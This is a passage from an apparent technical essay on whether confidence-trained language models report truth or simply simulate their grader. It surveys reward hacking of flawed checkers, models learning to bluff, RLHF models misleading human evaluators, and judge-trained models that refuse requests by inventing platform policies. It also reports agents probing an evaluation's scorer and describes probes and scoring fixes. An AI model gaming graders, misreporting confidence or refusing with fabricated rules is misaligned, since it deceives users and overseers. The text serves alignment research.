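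The checker's initial error rate did not predict how far accuracy fell. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. The outcome depended on whether the model sometimes produced the trigger and how much it gained by doing so. One trigger worked only half the time, and the models never exploited it because they gained too little from it.

The checker that accepted near misses comes closest to a supervisor with a mistaken view of what is right. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. The models had learned its standard of correctness and had nothing left to learn from it. If the models had also stated a confidence, they would have earned the most reward by stating close to 100% for nearly all of these answers, right or wrong.

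Naturally occurring errors have sometimes done less harm. In one experiment in the survey, weak test suites for Python exercises raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. In another study, which took its wrong answer keys from the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

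Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce an error, and much less on how often the error occurs. That rule is sensible for training answers, but confidence training can do harm under a weaker condition, because the model only needs to recognize the error. Suppose that some Python exercises have weak tests and the model cannot weaken the tests on the others. Its programs may stay as good as before, because it has nothing to exploit. But it can still raise its stated confidence on the exercises where almost any program passes. An experiment that finds accuracy unharmed therefore does not show whether confidence trained on the same verdicts would also have been unharmed.

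### A verdict that no checker can confirm

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a case in which the checker can confirm one verdict but not the other. A model judges whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a machine can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which tests can never fully confirm. The model receives a reward of b each time it answers "correct", whether or not that is true, and r for each counterexample that works.

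A model that bluffs by calling a buggy program "correct" always receives a reward b. If it honestly reports the bug, it receives a reward r only when its counterexample works. If that happens with probability w, honesty earns wr on average, which is more than bluffing earns when wr/b is above 1. Before this training, one of the models produced working counterexamples 73.5% of the time. If both rewards were 1, it would earn 1 for each bluff and an average of 0.735 for each honest attempt.

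Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their tests on logic puzzles with the same structure, and some on code and school mathematics, where the verdict "I don't know" was always rewarded. Across the seven conditions, no run with wr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honesty on 20% or fewer of the relevant items. Below 1, runs collapsed unless the model's honest attempts improved quickly enough. In one condition at 0.95, all four runs shifted towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. In another four runs, random rewards with the same average replaced the checker's, so improvement did not increase the reward, and all four collapsed.

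Increasing the reward for honesty works only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

The collapsed models kept the relevant knowledge. In the simpler version of the logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a classifier to the model's internal activations before the training, and it could still recover the true verdict afterwards. The model's report no longer matched what it represented internally, as in the vault example. The models were small, the researchers rewarded bluffs deliberately, and the report was a plain verdict without a probability. Still, a grader that accepts "correct" for every program is an extreme form of one that misses subtle faults, and the models learned to give the verdict it rewarded.

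### Models trained against judges and people

Essays and advice often have no answer key, so a judge's opinion is the only signal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained other models against those judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to evaluate the resulting models.

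Models trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually earned nearly the top score from their own judge, while the gold standard's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold standard's scores rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers found out why by reading the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained in this way. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, the model had learned to refuse the request, invent a platform policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. The gold standard gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model scored 89.6%,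 ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The smaller judges had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without the reasoning, the trained models no longer scored well with the gold standard. The reasoning probably passed on the gold standard's blind spots, which the trained model then found through the smaller judge. On ordinary responses, the best judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard almost as closely as the best one with it, so measuring that agreement would not have revealed the difference.

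This finding complicates tests of calibration. Catching a grader simulator requires a better grader, but if that grader shares the training grader's mistakes, or was the source of them, the simulator will look calibrated under both. Gupta and Joshi cite a related measurement, in which nine leading model judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

People can be misled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval, without asking them to deceive anyone. People with limited time then judged the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. The training made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the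 texts and 18% on the programs.

These models learned to produce what a judge accepts, whereas a confidence-trained model has the easier job of predicting what the judge will accept. There is some sign that capable agents look for such information when they can act on it. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

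### Confidence that transfers between models

Kapoor and colleagues trained one model to predict whether another model's answers were correct. Mistral 7B's predictions separated LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 7B's own predictions did. This bears on what confidence training teaches, because earlier work had suggested that a model judges its own answers best, which would make confidence a form of self-knowledge.

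Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the trained models use the answers at all. They suggest that a person who speaks only English might guess how likely a friend is to make a mistake in a foreign language by recognizing the language and remembering the friend's record in it, without understanding what the friend says. To see whether the models were doing something similar, the researchers kept the original marks in the training set but replaced the answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could predict the mark.

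A model trained on these scrambled examples did surprisingly well, about as well as a small classifier trained on the unmodified model's last layer, but significantly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Classifiers using general-purpose numerical summaries of the text, from separate and much simpler models, were also competitive with the small classifier. A good part of learned confidence therefore seems to come from recognizing which questions the model tends to get wrong, and the rest from how the answer relates to the question.

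The result is equally consistent with honest reporting and with the models having become general predictors of the grader's verdicts, because both kinds of reporter should transfer between models. The truth probability p doesn't depend on who gave the answer, so a direct translator that knows French history can assess another model's claim about a French king as easily as its own. A grader simulator can assess it too, because the grader's habits stay the same when a different model writes the answer.

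The transfer counts against the idea that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's private information about its own reliability. But Mistral may have had more knowledge than LLaMA-2, and so assessed LLaMA-2's answers better despite having no access to its internal states. This could hide a modest advantage from self-knowledge.

The training verdicts could separate the two reporters only if some verdicts were wrong and the model could both predict those errors and detect that they were errors. Kapoor and colleagues wanted accurate verdicts and had no reason to introduce such errors, so p and q were presumably close on most of their questions.

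### Confidence trained on biased verdicts

The most direct test would train a model's stated confidence on verdicts with a deliberate, learnable bias, then score that confidence against the truth. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though the literature is growing so quickly that one could easily have gone unnoticed. The studies above come close. Egashira and colleagues planted biased verdicts but trained only answers. Kapoor and colleagues trained confidence, but on verdicts they had tried to make accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded a report that the model had enough information to identify as false, but the report was not a probability.

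The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from ordinary training on human preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a study of the reward models used in that training, which learn to predict which response people will prefer. The reward models often favoured responses that expressed high confidence, whether or not they were correct, and this bias led the language models trained against them to state more confidence than was warranted.

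However, the mechanism differs from the one in confidence training. The reward model gave higher scores to confident language without comparing the stated confidence with a verdict on the answer. A proper scoring rule removes that bias because it penalizes high confidence in a rejected answer, but it doesn't correct any bias in the verdict itself. The overconfidence shows that models will adjust their stated confidence to score better with a biased grader, but it doesn't show how precisely they can learn which false answers the grader will accept.

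## Telling the two reporters apart

After confidence training, a developer normally checks the model's calibration on new questions, using the training grader to mark the answers. A grader simulator passes this check perfectly because the check measures how well the model predicts the grader.

A hypothetical set of 500 answers shows what the check misses. The truth probability and the verdict probability are both 95% for 200 ordinary answers and both 60% for 100 doubtful ones. Another 100 are popular misconceptions like the Great Wall answer, with a truth probability of 2% and a verdict probability of 95%. The last 100 are unfamiliar truths like "none", with a truth probability of 97% and a verdict probability of 10%. The table shows how a perfect grader simulator scores on all 500.

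| Stated confidence | Answers | Accepted by the grader | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 285 (95%) | 192 (64%) |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| 10% | 100 | 10 (10%) | 97 (97%) |

For the model that predicts its grader, the average gap between stated confidence and observed rate is zero when measured against the grader's scores and 0.36 when measured against the truth. For a direct translator, the two figures are swapped. A developer who chose between the models using the ordinary check, which relies on the grader's scores, would discard the honest one.

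Adding a second grader of the same kind doesn't help much in telling the two reporters apart. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, had a second model regrade some of the responses to see whether the finding depended on the grader. Of 1,491 responses that one grader marked correct, the other marked 1,485 correct, and the effect was the same size with either. That rules out a quirk of one grader, but not a mistake in the reference solution or a misunderstanding that both graders share.

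### Better graders and known mistakes

A much better grader can separate the reporters if it has something the training grader lacked, such as a machine-checked proof, more time, or the eventual outcome of a forecast. The useful answers are those on which the two graders disagree. When the training grader accepts an answer and the better one rejects it, a stated confidence of about 95% is evidence for the simulator, while low confidence is evidence for the direct translator. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such cases because the two graders agree on most answers.

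This test can miss a simulator if the better grader shares the training grader's mistakes, as model judges often do. It can also mistake an honest model for a simulator, because an honest model that has learned the misconception will also state 95%. High confidence in a false answer is therefore evidence of simulation only if the model has learned that the answer is false.

One way to find out is to give the model a task that depends on the fact without asking about it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses such questions to measure how deeply a model holds a claim. For the Great Wall, a tester could ask how wide an object on Earth must be to be visible to the naked eye from the Moon. A model that answers "about a hundred kilometres", gives the wall's width as a few metres, and still states 95% confidence in the claim has the knowledge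 it needs to see that the claim is false. But it may have failed to put the two facts together, so one such case proves little.

If the developer already knows some of the grader's habits, an easier test is to compare the model's confidence in matched pairs of answers, which doesn't require anyone to know whether the answers are right. For a grader that uses exact match, the pair can be two wordings of one answer, such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Since both wordings are true or both are false, a direct translator should state the same confidence in each, while a simulator should state higher confidence in the wording that is more likely to be in the answer key.

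When the grader is misinformed, the pair can be two false answers that differ in popularity. Sturgeon and colleagues built statements like these for historical figures. Some were false claims the person would have believed, such as the view among Darwin's contemporaries that an ether transmits light. Others were false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected. For the Moon question, a tester could compare the Great Wall with the Golden Gate Bridge. A direct translator that knows the facts gives both a confidence near zero.

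An honest model might still rate the Great Wall higher, because it has read the claim so often that it is less sure the claim is false. Models also respond to wording for reasons unrelated to any grader. The comparison is therefore most informative when the tester also runs it on the same model from before confidence training. If training widened the gap within pairs, the grader's habits are the most likely cause.

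A clean result is harder to interpret. Many texts debunk famous misconceptions, so a model may answer those correctly and still fail on obscure ones. More seriously, anyone who can list a grader's mistakes knows more than the grader, so a model that simulates a careful expert would get the whole list right.

### Asking about the truth and the grader separately

A tester can also ask the model directly, in separate conversations, how likely an answer is to be true and how likely the grader is to accept it. The tester can then compare both replies with the confidence the model states in its trained format.

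| Trained confidence | "Is it true?" | "Would the grader accept it?" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 95% | Grader simulator |
| 2% | 2% | 95% | Direct translator, on this item |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Undecided |

The first row would be strong evidence of a simulator, because the model distinguishes what is true from what the grader would accept, and its trained confidence matches the latter. The last row can't rule out a simulator, because it could come from either a model that is honestly mistaken or a simulator whose training has spread to every question about truth. That spread seems quite likely when "Is it true?" so closely resembles "How likely is your answer to be correct?"

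The second question may also prompt the model to invent a disagreement, since it implies that the grader might be wrong. Items on which the grader is reliable serve as a control. If the model reports a gap on those too, it is following the hint.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which developers train a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. The persona runs on the same network, so it can draw on the model's internal states without an outside tool to decode them. But someone has to judge the persona's reports during its training, and if that judge shares the grader's misconceptions, the persona can learn them too. Testers could also change the description of the evaluator, an idea that *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds into training.

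### Contrast-consistent search

The remaining test looks past the model's statements to its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from them. If a probe for truth gives the Great Wall answer a low score while the model states 95% confidence, that is evidence for the grader simulator. If the probe agrees with the stated confidence on items where the grader errs, that is evidence for the direct translator, provided the probe tracks truth.

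The condition is hard to meet because a probe learns to predict whatever its labels record. The small network that Kapoor and colleagues trained on a model's last layer was a probe whose labels were a grader's verdicts, so its target was q. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features share this logical structure.

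Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a set of yes-no questions and writes each one out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the model's activations for both texts. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed merely by detecting the last word. The probe turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1. If y is the number for "Yes" and n the number for "No", training minimizes the average over all questions of

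(y − (1 − n))² + min(y, n)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second term penalizes hedging, since a probe that always gave 0.5 would make the first term zero without learning anything.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the same material. The probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for models that lean towards one reply. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

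Another of their experiments is more relevant to dishonest reports. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, to see if the model would continue the pattern. The question-answering model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models did not continue the pattern, so the evidence that the probe stays accurate when a model answers wrongly comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

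The method also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50%. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger wrote that readers had taken too much from the results. He found that some probes with random weights did well once he allowed them the same choice.

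### A simulated speaker's opinion

A deeper problem is that a probe can achieve a low loss by tracking popular belief instead of the truth, because probabilities based on a misconception can be just as consistent. On the question of whether an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall with the naked eye, a probe that tracks the truth might give 0.02 for "Yes" and 0.98 for "No", for a loss of 0.0004. A probe that tracks popular belief might give 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.0025. Both losses are far below the 0.25 for a probe that always gives 0.5 to both answers.

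Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved the general result. For any way of sorting questions into two groups, however arbitrary, a probe that outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" in one group, and the reverse in the other, has a loss of zero. A low loss is therefore no reason to expect that the probe has found truth in particular. Which feature the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

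Their experiments support this. In one, the probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added a random remark to each review, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews themselves. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may only have detected whether the word in the remark matched the word at the end of the text, without representing her opinion.

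That explanation doesn't fit a subtler experiment about the topics of short texts. The examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text in question, yet almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted the wrong answer she would have given about companies. Two other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the right answer.

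A grader is in the same position as Alice, and is probably a worse distraction for a probe. Confidence training rewards the model for working out the grader's opinion on every item, so that opinion may become more prominent in the activations. A probe could then find it more easily and mistake it for the feature we want, even though this training is the reason we need a probe.

### Models trained to err on cue

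To test probes properly, researchers need a model that demonstrably knows the answer and reports something else. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training each of eight models on each of twelve sets of questions. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob's labels mark a sum as true if its first digit is one too high, so the model learns to call "12 + 35 = 57" true for Bob and false for Alice.

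The researchers then trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check simple, honest cases and wants to know about difficult, dishonest ones. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between those scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89% of the gap.

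Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth even when the model was answering for Bob, while some on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that gave nearly the full signal on the kind of question used for training, a rule that needs no labels from Bob.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when its probes were trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they were trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Its supposed advantage was that it could use hard cases without labels, but having labels for easy cases helped more. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise reports that truth probes generalize reasonably well from limited supervision.

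Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect dishonesty without recovering the right answer. They recorded how probe scores varied across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged items that didn't fit that pattern. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. It worked less well on the sets where the models had not really learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it was detecting more than Bob's name.

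These are the most encouraging results for anyone who hopes to read p from a model that states q, but they correspond only partly to confidence training. Training preserved a truthful mode in the quirky models, whereas a confidence-trained model gets the same reward rule on every question. A thorough grader simulator would also do the same kind of computation on every item, so a detector of unusual patterns might not flag the misconceptions. Such a detector is better suited to a model that is mostly honest but has learned an exception.

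Another limit is that the probes couldn't have distinguished the truth from careful human opinion, because the two agreed on the questions in the experiment. Alice's answers were correct, but they were also what a well-informed person would say. The probes only distinguished the truth from Bob's peculiar rules, most of which nobody believes.

### Probes since 2025

Sturgeon and colleagues tested how truth probes respond when a model plays a character. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, on 300 questions answered in the voice of each historical figure. The model took on the identity 98% of the time. But on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the probe scores for falsehoods the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05. When challenged on such a claim, the model defended it 14% of the time.

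So the model's speech can change a great deal while the probe's reading barely changes. But the character still affected the readings. For all 15 figures, falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher, relative to their starting scores, than falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that such probes may partly track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found a similar effect when models adopted liberal and conservative personas. Truth probes gave significantly different readings for some controversial statements, and all but one of these differences went in the expected direction.

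Deeper training changed the probe scores more. A procedure that instils a character's worldview raised the scores of falsehoods the character believes by 0.12, and the model then defended those falsehoods 62% of the time. Training that produces broadly malicious behaviour raised the scores of one class of falsehoods, about historical atrocities, by 0.28. Nobody knows whether confidence training is more like role-play or these deeper forms of training. If it is like role-play, a probe could show that the model's report differs from what it knows. If it changes what the model represents as true, the probe and the report could both match the grader's mistake, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model was honest.

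Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier evaluations were too easy for these methods, because truth was usually the most prominent feature in the data. They added distractions to pairs of mathematical solutions, such as a character who agrees with one of them at random. They also used politicians' statements, where a method might detect political leaning instead of accuracy. Most methods found the more prominent feature, regardless of the prompt. This included probes trained on easy labelled examples, so the success with the quirky models may not carry over. Combining methods helped only partly, and none was reliable.

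Results are better when the concept is prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Given pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the method picked out the man's post 80% of the time. Human annotators did so about 60% of the time, so the method's labels can't simply have been the ones those annotators would have given. On an invented task of preferring poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

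### Questions beyond human ability

A search of a model's activations might find several features that behave like truth, including the model's own belief and its prediction of what a human would say. Collin Burns, first author of the paper on contrast-consistent search, proposed a way to choose between them using questions too hard for any human. The feature for what a human would say should be near 50/50 on such a question, because a human wouldn't know the answer. If the model is capable enough to answer, the feature for its own belief should be close to 0 or 1. Burns expected models to represent only a few truth-like features, in which case a handful of these questions could be enough to identify the right one.

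Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and people who hold any of these beliefs may be confident where most people are not. A model could therefore answer an unanswerable question confidently because it is simulating someone with unfounded confidence.

Another critic objected that the simulated human might be confident and wrong. People are often sure of themselves when they have missed a subtle fact but think they have all the relevant information, or when somebody has deceived them. For example, a convincing fake would leave the SmartVault's owner confident that nothing was wrong. Burns answered that researchers choose the test questions, so they can pick ones on which people have no opinion. The critic agreed that this might work.

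The answer seems right but incomplete. It lets researchers identify a feature using questions where people are undecided, but they need to use that feature on questions where people are confidently mistaken, and they would have to trust that it still represents the model's belief there.

A grader with no opinion must still accept or reject, which complicates the argument further because a simulator predicts that verdict. Suppose a model knows that a mathematical conjecture is false. It writes one argument for the conjecture and another for its negation, and states a confidence in each conclusion. The numbers below are invented, and only the first row comes from a direct translator.

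| Reporter and grader | Conjecture | Negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Simulator of a grader who guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Simulator of a grader who accepts any argument without a visible error | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Simulator of a grader who rejects whatever they can't confirm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Simulator of a grader who firmly believes the conjecture | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

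Burns's signature works only for the grader who guesses. In the other three cases, the simulator is confident about questions the grader can't answer, so a tester who took confidence as a sign of the model's own belief would be wrong in all three.

The sums offer a partial replacement, because checking them doesn't require a grader who knows the answer. A lenient grader may accept both a conjecture and its negation, and a strict one may reject both. A simulator that has learned either habit will state confidences that don't add up to 1. An honest model with muddled beliefs could also fail this test, so a tester should look for sums that are consistently too high or too low in the direction of the grader's known habit. The firm believer's simulator passes, since 0.95 and 0.05 add up to 1, and exposing it still takes someone who can find out that the conjecture is false.

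## Changing the training so that the truth pays

A grader simulator gains its advantage on items where the verdict probability q differs from the truth probability p. Developers can narrow that difference by improving the verdicts, or keep the verdicts and change how the reward uses them. A more radical proposal uses no verdicts and scores each answer by how well it predicts other answers.

### Better labels

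Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. For each answer, the developers generate an alternative and ask someone to compare the two. The answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest reporter then gets no penalty when people are unsure.

The rule is harder to apply to probabilities, since a single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 10% is unambiguously worse than one of 90%. Developers could instead keep the Brier reward and apply it only where the grader is sure, but the grader would still confidently approve the Great Wall answer. Leaving out the cases where the grader is unsure also biases the model's reported confidence, even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose a grader of mathematical proofs confirms 60% of the sound arguments, finds the error in 20% of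 the unsound ones, and gives no verdict on the rest. If the model thinks an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, it expects the grader to accept it with probability 0.30 and reject it with probability 0.10. The reward counts only these cases, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

Christiano and colleagues would also train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong. For the Moon question, the critic could mention that the Great Wall is only a few metres wide. Making the grader unsure enough to withhold a verdict is sufficient, even without proof that the answer is false, because it removes a bad label. They expect this to be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude. But the critic also learns from people, and if they reward it for caveats they find convincing, the training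 won't encourage it to raise ones they can't follow, such as an obscure flaw in a long proof.

Another proposal is to find the few most harmful labels. Developers would collect some questions on which an honest reporter and a human simulator disagree. They would then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a given output, to find the labels that pushed the model towards the simulator. They could discard these labels or check them more carefully. This suits a data set with a handful of errors better than one in which 4% of the items are popular misconceptions.

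A simpler screen would recheck any verdict to which the model gave a low probability, but developers would have to run it with a copy of the model from before confidence training. When the model states 2% for the Great Wall claim, the grader's approval gives a logarithmic loss of 3.9, so the screen would flag it. Once the model has learned to state 95%, the loss is 0.05 and the screen would miss the bad label.

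Just as the vault operator stages thefts and labels them, a programmer could hide a fault in some code and then reject the claim that the code is correct. The same limit applies. A model that checks for every fault a programmer might plant would match all the labels but still approve code with a fault that no programmer understands.

Christiano and colleagues also consider AI assistants that do research and explain the results to the labeller. They object that training a network directly may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be much easier to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The predictor would then contain information that even the assisted labeller lacks, and a reporter could get a perfect score by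 simulating the assisted labeller.

For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend combining labels from people who make different mistakes with a small amount of extremely careful data. That small amount may not much change which confidence scores best on average. Suppose an expert who is always right replaces the misinformed grader on one item in ten, and the model can't tell which items. The best-scoring confidence in the Great Wall answer falls only from 95% to 86%. The expert would have to grade almost half the items to bring it down to 50%.

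They would also train several reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A user of confidence-trained models could likewise take the lowest of several stated confidences. This would catch the Great Wall answer if at least one model gave it an honest confidence. But it would also give low confidence to unfamiliar truths, since a single model that simulates the misinformed grader would lower the confidence in "none" to 10%.

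With better labels, the reward still peaks at q, but q is closer to p. Training still rewards the model for simulating its grader, but the grader is better. That may be enough for questions the improved grader can settle, or when the model already tends to be honest and only a few bad labels train it not to be.

### Correcting for known error rates

Developers can also accept the grader's mistakes and adjust the reward to compensate for them. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, took this idea from research on training classifiers with noisy labels. Let S(c, 1) be the score for a confidence of c if the answer is true, and S(c, 0) the score if it is false. As in the earlier formula for q, a is the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. The corrected rewards are

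accepted: [(1 − a)S(c, 1) − bS(c, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

rejected: [(1 − b)S(c, 0) − aS(c, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the grader accepts 10% of false answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of true ones (b = 0.2), and the model states a confidence of 0.9. An infallible grader using the Brier score would give −0.01 if the answer is true and −0.81 if it is false. The corrected reward is 0.219 for an accepted answer and −0.924 for a rejected one. Given the grader's error rates, the corrected reward averages −0.01 for a true answer and −0.81 for a false one. These averages match the infallible grader's rewards, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is p.

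When its assumptions hold, this correction completely removes the reward for simulating the grader. It also makes the training signal noisier, multiplying the reward's variance by 1/(1 − a − b)². Fiedler estimated 1 − a − b at 0.09 for one judge's verdicts on Gemma 3's biology answers, which would make the variance more than 120 times as large. If a and b add up to 1, as in the Moon examples, the formula divides by zero.

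The correction's main weakness is that it assumes one pair of error rates applies to every item. If the developers correct for a and b but an item has different rates, the confidence with the best expected Brier score is (q − a)/(1 − a − b), limited to the range from 0 to 1. The table applies the correction for a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 to three answers.

| Answer | Truth probability p | Best-paid confidence, uncorrected | Best-paid confidence, corrected |
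|---|---|---|---|
| One to which these rates apply | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| "The Great Wall of China" | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1 |
| "None" | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0 |

The correction fixes the first answer, where the distortion was fairly harmless, but makes both Moon answers worse. Developers could estimate separate rates for each kind of question, but they would normally need answers whose truth they know in every category, and a capable model may recognize categories that the developers haven't thought of.

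Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without any known answers, using only how often people agree. Three people mark each item, and the method records how often one person accepts an item, how often two people do, and how often all three do. If the markers' mistakes are independent of one another and equally likely on every item, these three frequencies determine the average error rates and the share of true items. The only other information needed is whether more than half the items are true. Without it, a group that always reported the opposite of what it saw would look the same as an honest one.

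On several sets of human judgements, scores computed this way ranked people's reports similarly to scores based on the truth. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a related method for scoring people's confidence in scientific claims. Under that method's assumptions, its estimation error approaches zero as the number of predictions grows.

Shared misconceptions violate the independence assumption, and more data cannot fix that. Suppose 60% of the items are true, and three judges accept all of them plus the same quarter of the false ones. Each judge then accepts the same 70% of the items, so the acceptance rates for single judges, pairs and all three are all 70%. The equations have a solution in which the judges never make mistakes and 70% of the items are true, so the method would treat the judges as perfect and apply no correction.

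### A judge that reports its own doubts

A verdict of 1 or 0 doesn't show how confident the grader was. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) instead uses a judge that reads a problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model from FuturixAI, where Agnihotri and Kapoor work. They query it with the options in both orders, average the results, and adjust the average with a two-parameter formula fitted to 1,024 answers of known correctness. The adjusted probability is the reward, and the judge never sees the answer key for the training problems.

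They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others. Training on the judge's rewards raised its accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key and 72.8% after training on random rewards. The judge's average reward stayed slightly below the model's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the model didn't seem to be learning to exploit the judge. Each result comes from a single training run. An ordinary judge built on the same underlying model had almost twice the calibration error, but training on its rewards still raised accuracy to 75.5%. That is too close to 76.8% to show that better calibration produced better answers.

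The judge was overconfident on harder material. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were right 17% of the time. In a separate test on code, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 before adjustment were right only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to limits on what the judge can know, since a model that reads code without running it can miss the unusual input that makes the code fail.

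Their experiments trained only answers, but the same judge could also train stated confidence. If the judge gives an answer probability r of being correct and the model states confidence c, a reward of −(c − r)² is highest in expectation when c is the model's best estimate of r. This would fix one fault of bare verdicts, because when the judge is 60% sure of an answer, the model would earn the highest reward by stating 60% confidence instead of 100%.

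But the number still reflects the judge's knowledge. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives 0.9 to each of 100 programs, 90 of which are correct. A model that can identify the ten faulty programs still scores highest by stating 0.9 for all 100. It is now a human simulator in the original sense, because it reports the judge's degree of belief instead of predicting a verdict.

### Answers that predict other answers

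Peer prediction needs no grader. Economists and computer scientists developed it for settings such as crowdsourcing, where nobody can check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

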